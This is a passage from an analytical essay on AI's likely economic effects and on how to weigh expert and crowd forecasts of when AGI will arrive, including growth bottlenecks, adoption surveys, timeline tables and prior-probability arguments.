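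Weak links also explain Baumol's cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players and about as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, so musicians have become no more productive. But their pay has to rise roughly in line with everyone else's, or they would take other jobs. Concerts, nursing and teaching therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods and take up a larger share of spending. Farming, by contrast, has become far more productive, and its share of American workers has fallen from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now, so even a vastly better tractor would hardly affect national income. AI could likewise make the work it does best a smaller part of the economy.

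The limit on how much AI can speed up work depends on the share of the work it can't do. If that share is 20%, the limit is five times the original speed, but at 10% it is ten times and at 1% a hundred times, so the last few tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks no tasks need remain out of reach, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, including supervising other AI systems, and train the next model on the recordings. That may well work for many tasks, but it won't help with tasks that people reserve for humans by law or by preference, and a model trained on recordings of managers might still make bad decisions in a situation none of them had faced.

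Jones and Tonetti's result also depends on history, because they set the numbers in their model from past automation. The model therefore can't easily show AI spreading through the economy much faster than earlier machines did, which is the possibility in dispute.

Even a strict bottleneck leaves room for large changes. Suppose mental work accounts for a third of the economy's costs and AI makes all of it free, while everything else stays the same. By the formula above, output would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓), or 1.5. Spread over ten years, this would add about four percentage points to annual growth, far more than computers ever did. But the 50% gain would happen only once, so growth would not accelerate indefinitely.

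### What businesses and workers have done so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by the autumn of 2025 about 10% did. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any part of the business, such as marketing or accounts, and the figure rose to about 18%. Much of that rise came from the new wording. About eight months later, the share answering yes to the broader question reached 22%. AI is spreading steadily, but nearly four out of five American firms still say they don't use it. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether one employee tried a chatbot or the whole company depends on AI.

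Surveys of individuals find much higher use. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and about 55% a year later. Only 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model, and about 30% had used the internet at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this compares a free website with a machine that cost thousands of dollars, and that it ignores how much people use each one. In the 2024 survey, generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it made those hours 25% more productive, it raised productivity across the whole economy by 0.125% to 0.875%.

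They sum up the point as "deployment is not diffusion". A chatbot can become available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but availability only gives them the opportunity to use it. A survey reported that most American doctors were using AI, but many of them were using it for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. About 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before.

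Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the distinction, but some of their evidence is becoming outdated. They observed that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users and then about a year to reach 200 million, which suggested that growth was slowing. But by October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. In Bick and colleagues' August 2025 survey, workers used generative AI in 5.7% of all working hours, well above the range for the previous year.

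More use doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while the number of software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads showed no matching increase. This is roughly what the bottleneck formula predicts. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole job 1.3 times as fast, then coding was about 36% of the job:

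1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

That is close to the third of the work that Narayanan assigns to the middle of his sandwich, and within the range of 9% to 61% that earlier studies of programmers found. The match may be partly luck, since the 180% figure is the top of its range and writing more code is not the same as writing it faster. The lack of extra downloads suggests that people's limited time and need for new software are a further bottleneck.

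National statistics are harder to interpret. American output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.4% a year between 2005 and the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2025 it grew at an annual rate of about 5%, though quarterly figures are volatile and statisticians often revise them. Some of the improvement could be due to AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI raised output per hour by up to 1.3% between the release of ChatGPT and August 2025, or a little under half a percentage point a year, if workers turned all the time they saved into extra output. But productivity was also growing quickly in 2024, when AI assisted with only a few percent of working hours, so something else must explain much of the improvement.

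Productivity figures for electricity and computers were weak at first, so weak figures for AI now would not show that its eventual effect will be small. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. When a firm spends a year retraining its staff and reorganising its work, the statistics include the cost but not the value of the new way of working, so measured productivity dips before it rises. The early data therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the timing, but fit almost any view of how large the change will be.

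### Speed and scale

In his interview with Narayanan, Mounk agrees that the transformation will take decades, but he isn't sure that they agree about how large it will be. Narayanan sees AI as doing for mental work what earlier machines did for physical work.

Some critics think that this comparison undermines the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they will move to when machines take over mental work too. It argues that if AI systems gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do, "normal" is the wrong word, however long that takes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that effects that arrive gradually at first could still become unlike those of any earlier technology.

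Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will do new kinds of work even if machines eventually take over every task that exists today. That has happened before, but earlier machines could not also learn the new tasks. If AI could, people would keep their role mainly because laws, customers or employers insisted on having a responsible human. Narayanan seems to accept part of this. In his July 2026 talk, he urged AI researchers to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to machines, and warned of a stronger political backlash if they let AI do their work. Such AI could spread as slowly as electricity did, but people would stay in charge only where they had decided to, a decision they never had to make about electricity.

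## How likely is such a change within a single lifetime?

A "lifetime" could mean the years an adult has left or the whole life of a child born now. An average 40-year-old in a rich country will live until about 2065, and a child born there in 2026 will probably live past 2100. The change here is one as large as the Industrial Revolution, Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI. Researchers seldom survey people about that directly. They usually ask when AGI will arrive, so an estimate has to start from those dates and allow for the chance that AGI arrives without changing the world that much.

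### When forecasters expect AGI

In spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a middle date of 2047. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, AGI is a system that anyone can buy and that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human work.

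People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50). That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057.

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, four times since 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. They gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and those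 at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less.

The same survey also shows how much the wording matters. When researchers estimated the date by which machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report attributes it to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases. A likelier reason is that respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and it is easier to doubt that a machine could replace a surgeon than that it could do "every task".

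In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people on the website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a single system must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. The forecast was August 2028 for a weaker version of the test, which leaves out the car and includes the Winograd puzzles and a 1980s video game.

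The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

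| Forecasters | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI alone does AI research better than the best people alone | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
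| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI can beat top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. AI research happens on computers, and a program can often check the results, so a system could take over that research long before it could do the work of a lawyer or a plumber. With a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% said it existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

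But forecasters also disagree about the same event. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, yet the median LEAP expert gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). The LEAP experts answered six months earlier, but they would have had to change their minds enormously since then to agree with Lifland and colleagues.

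### The revision of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a report that METR published on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. They attributed this mostly to AI helping with the research. The pace was faster than public data up to September had suggested, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

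Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They couldn't establish why the model had been so wrong. When they extended the recent trends in several ways, they got dates for the superhuman researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028.

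The group's dates have also moved in the other direction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. At the time, 2027 was the group's most likely year for AGI, though they thought it would probably come later. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By August 2026 their dates had become slightly earlier, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and in November they jumped forward. When a date moves by several years twice within twelve months, it is safer to rely on the range than on the date.

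Readers can't check the evidence behind the latest change, because Anthropic had METR's most important data redacted as commercially sensitive. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

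In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the forecasters are using the wrong data. He compares their forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. The forecasts imply that by 2027 AI should complete tasks that take a person years. But on real research work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which makes the most dramatic claims but hasn't published the same detail.

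METR and Naam could both be right. METR's finding is about tests with clear answers, while Naam's argument is about ordinary work, where somebody has to decide what the problem is. If test scores keep rising and progress on ordinary work keeps lagging, AI could meet the easier definitions in the table within a few years but take decades to meet the harder ones.

### From AGI to an industrial revolution

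LEAP's figures allow a rough estimate for the 40-year-old. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI this century by the 75% chance that it comes by 2065, if it comes at all, gives:

0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The next step is to estimate the chance that AGI would bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. No survey gives a good figure for this, so the two figures used below are assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly and run into bottlenecks might say 30%, and someone who expects it to take over scientific research might say 80%.

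0.60 × 0.30 = 18%

0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

The table repeats the calculation for people of other ages, using the date in LEAP's forecast closest to the end of an average life.

| Age in 2026 | Date used | Chance of AGI by then | Chance of the change, assuming 30% | Chance of the change, assuming 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2039 | 20% | 6% | 16% |
| 60 | 2050 | 40% | 12% | 32% |
| 40 | 2065 | 60% | 18% | 48% |
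| Newborn | 2100 | 80% | 24% | 64% |

For a newborn, disagreement about what AGI would do matters far more than disagreement about when it will arrive. Most of the argument about dates is over whether it will come in 2027 or 2050, and the child will probably be alive either way. LEAP's growth forecasts suggest that most of the panel would put the probability of such a change within the child's lifetime nearer 30% than 80%, at least if the change is measured by economic growth.

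The calculation leaves out the time between inventing AGI and feeling its effects. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. If that takes ten years, AGI must arrive by 2055 for the 40-year-old to see the change. The chance of that is about 47% based on LEAP's figures, which lowers the results from 18% and 48% to 14% and 37%.

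On the other hand, a change this large could come without AGI. Narrower AI systems might greatly speed up science, or people might invent something important that has little to do with AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a change by 2065 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. That adds 0.40 × 0.10, or four percentage points, to the original results.

There is also a statistical problem. The 80% and the 75% are separate medians, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

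| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2065, if before 2100 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| C | 95% | 30% | 29% |

Multiplying the medians gives 60%, but the median panellist's answer is 45%. With other numbers the product could be too low instead, and only the individual answers would show which. AI Impacts avoids this problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgement calls. Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the researchers were sure of AGI by 2030 and the other half were sure it was impossible, the average would be a 50% chance by 2030, which none of them believed.

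So 18% and 48% are what follows from certain beliefs, not the panel's forecast. They are still useful, because even the sceptical version gives the 40-year-old a nearly one in five chance of seeing such a change.

### The record of AI forecasts

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted it within twenty years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to hold them to it soon.

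The current surveys fall in the same range. AI Impacts' researchers were looking 18 years ahead in 2024, and LEAP's experts 24 years ahead in 2026. But AI Impacts' predicted date became 19 years earlier between 2016, when it was 45 years off, and 2024. If AGI were always twenty years away, the date would become a year later every year. The targets haven't become easier either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the date experts gave for even odds fell between 2040 and 2050, much like today's. That survey was about a machine as good as a typical person at most professions, whereas LEAP's machine has to beat top professionals.

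Another suspicion is that forecasters place the event within their own lives because they hope to see it, or to have it save them from dying, but two studies give reason to doubt this. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed around 1990 that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds to computers tended to give dates close to their own seventieth birthdays. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala looked for the pattern in their data and didn't find it. If researchers in the 2016 survey by AI Impacts had been choosing dates that suited their own lifespans, senior ones should have given earlier dates than junior ones, but seniority made no difference. Forecasts did differ greatly by where researchers had studied. Researchers from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74.

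Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, a widely repeated finding that Katja Grace later traced to a spreadsheet error. Both authors agreed with her. It remains unclear whether expertise helps much. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how reliable its forecasters are.

The outcomes we do have suggest that forecasters have recently been too cautious about what AI would be able to do:

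- In August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, to reach about 13% by the following June. It reached 50%.
- In 2022, superforecasters saw a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts saw an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored high enough for gold in July 2025.
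- In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance of 30% or less that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 81% or more.

The last of these seems to have been settled fourteen years early. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified it the next day using Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. AI didn't do it alone, since Alpöge chose the approach, but he says Claude made advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

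These misses are all in the same direction, and 2.3% is hard to defend. A surprising result alone doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. A few forecasters did much better. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an account of the years to 2026 that anticipated much of what followed, including models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* emphasizes this success, though Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on *AI 2027*. One good forecast is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but it doesn't show that his dates for AGI will be right.

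Forecasts about jobs and daily life, by contrast, have tended to expect change too soon. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would be better than them within five years. Nearly ten years later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. If these patterns hold, the forecast dates for AGI are more likely to be too late than too early, and the delay between AGI and its effects is likely to be longer than its supporters think. These corrections move the estimate for the 40-year-old in opposite directions, and the record is too short to show which is larger.

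### The argument that our time is unlikely to be special

All these forecasts start from what AI is doing now. We could instead ask how likely a great change in our lifetime would seem before considering that evidence. Every generation has had people who believed they were living at the turning point of history, and nearly all of them were wrong.

The philosopher William MacAskill developed this thought in an essay of 2019 and a later paper, "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" He calls a time influential, roughly, if people who want to improve the long-run future can do more good with their resources then than at other times. If humanity lasts a million years, it will live through ten thousand centuries, and only one can be the most influential. Before looking at the evidence, then, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000. Suppose we now find evidence that is a hundred times more likely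 if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. The chance rises only to about 1%:

(0.0001 × 100) ÷ (0.0001 × 100 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.0099

MacAskill doubts that the evidence is strong enough to overcome such long odds. He adds that people's ability to shape the future has grown with their knowledge, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do. He accepts that the present could still be unusually influential.

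Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher, replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and that neither argument casts much doubt on the idea. The first argument depends on treating our century as a random draw from all ten thousand. But we know it is early, and early centuries may matter more, because a catastrophe in one of them would prevent all the later ones. Overcoming long odds also takes less evidence than it might seem. The chance that a particular six numbers will win the British lottery is about 1 in 45 million, but most people believe the result when they read it in a newspaper.

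Even if MacAskill is right, his argument has little bearing on whether a 40-year-old will see another industrial revolution. Farming and industry both transformed the world, but at most one of them can have begun at the most influential time in history. Many more such changes could come without our time being the most influential.

Karnofsky challenges the idea that we live in an ordinary time at all. In "The Most Important Century", a series of essays from 2021, he points out that economic growth of 2% a year, which feels normal, can't last for another ten thousand years. By then the economy would be this many times larger:

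1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

If modern economic growth continued long enough, each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have to support a million economies the size of today's. This growth is only about two centuries old, so it is a brief episode in human history, whether it ends in an explosion of new technology, a slowdown or a collapse. Anyone alive during it is therefore living in a strange period.

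This argument is a strong reply to people who dismiss predictions of radical change because they sound wild, but it doesn't show that the change will come soon. If growth is equally likely to end at any point in the next ten thousand years, the chance that it ends within 70 years is only 0.7%. Sunlight sets a tighter limit, which energy use growing at 2% a year would reach in about 460 years, and 70 years is 15% of that. Growth could also end by gradually slowing down, as world growth has since the 1970s, which would be nothing like an industrial revolution. Karnofsky therefore based his own forecast on other evidence, mainly about AI. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

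Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, tries to work out what someone should believe who knows when AI research began, and how much effort people have put into it, but nothing about how well it is going. His method extends a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events that have never happened. Each year of research is an attempt with an unknown chance of success, and each failure makes success next year look a little less likely. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, and n years have passed without success, then:

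chance of success in the next m years = m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

AI became a field of research in 1956, so n is now 70. Laplace's own rule amounts to setting N at 2, which gives a 50% chance of AGI in the next 70 years. But it implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in 1957, which is absurd. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research projects succeed and how often very disruptive technologies appear, and settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

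| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next 70 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |

Davidson also made versions in which each increase in the number of researchers or computing power counts as an attempt, so years with more research count for more. Combining them, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

These figures are far below LEAP's 80%, but Davidson meant them as a starting point. He deliberately left out everything that AI systems have achieved, so anyone who uses his estimate has to take that evidence into account. To get from 16% to 80%, a person has to think that AI's achievements so far are about 21 times more likely in a world where AGI arrives within 70 years than in one where it doesn't. If the starting point is 29%, a factor of about 10 is enough. Someone who sees the proof of the Riemann hypothesis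 as a sign that the other human abilities will follow could easily accept a factor of 21, while someone who sees it as a success at one kind of task, like Deep Blue's, would choose a much lower one.
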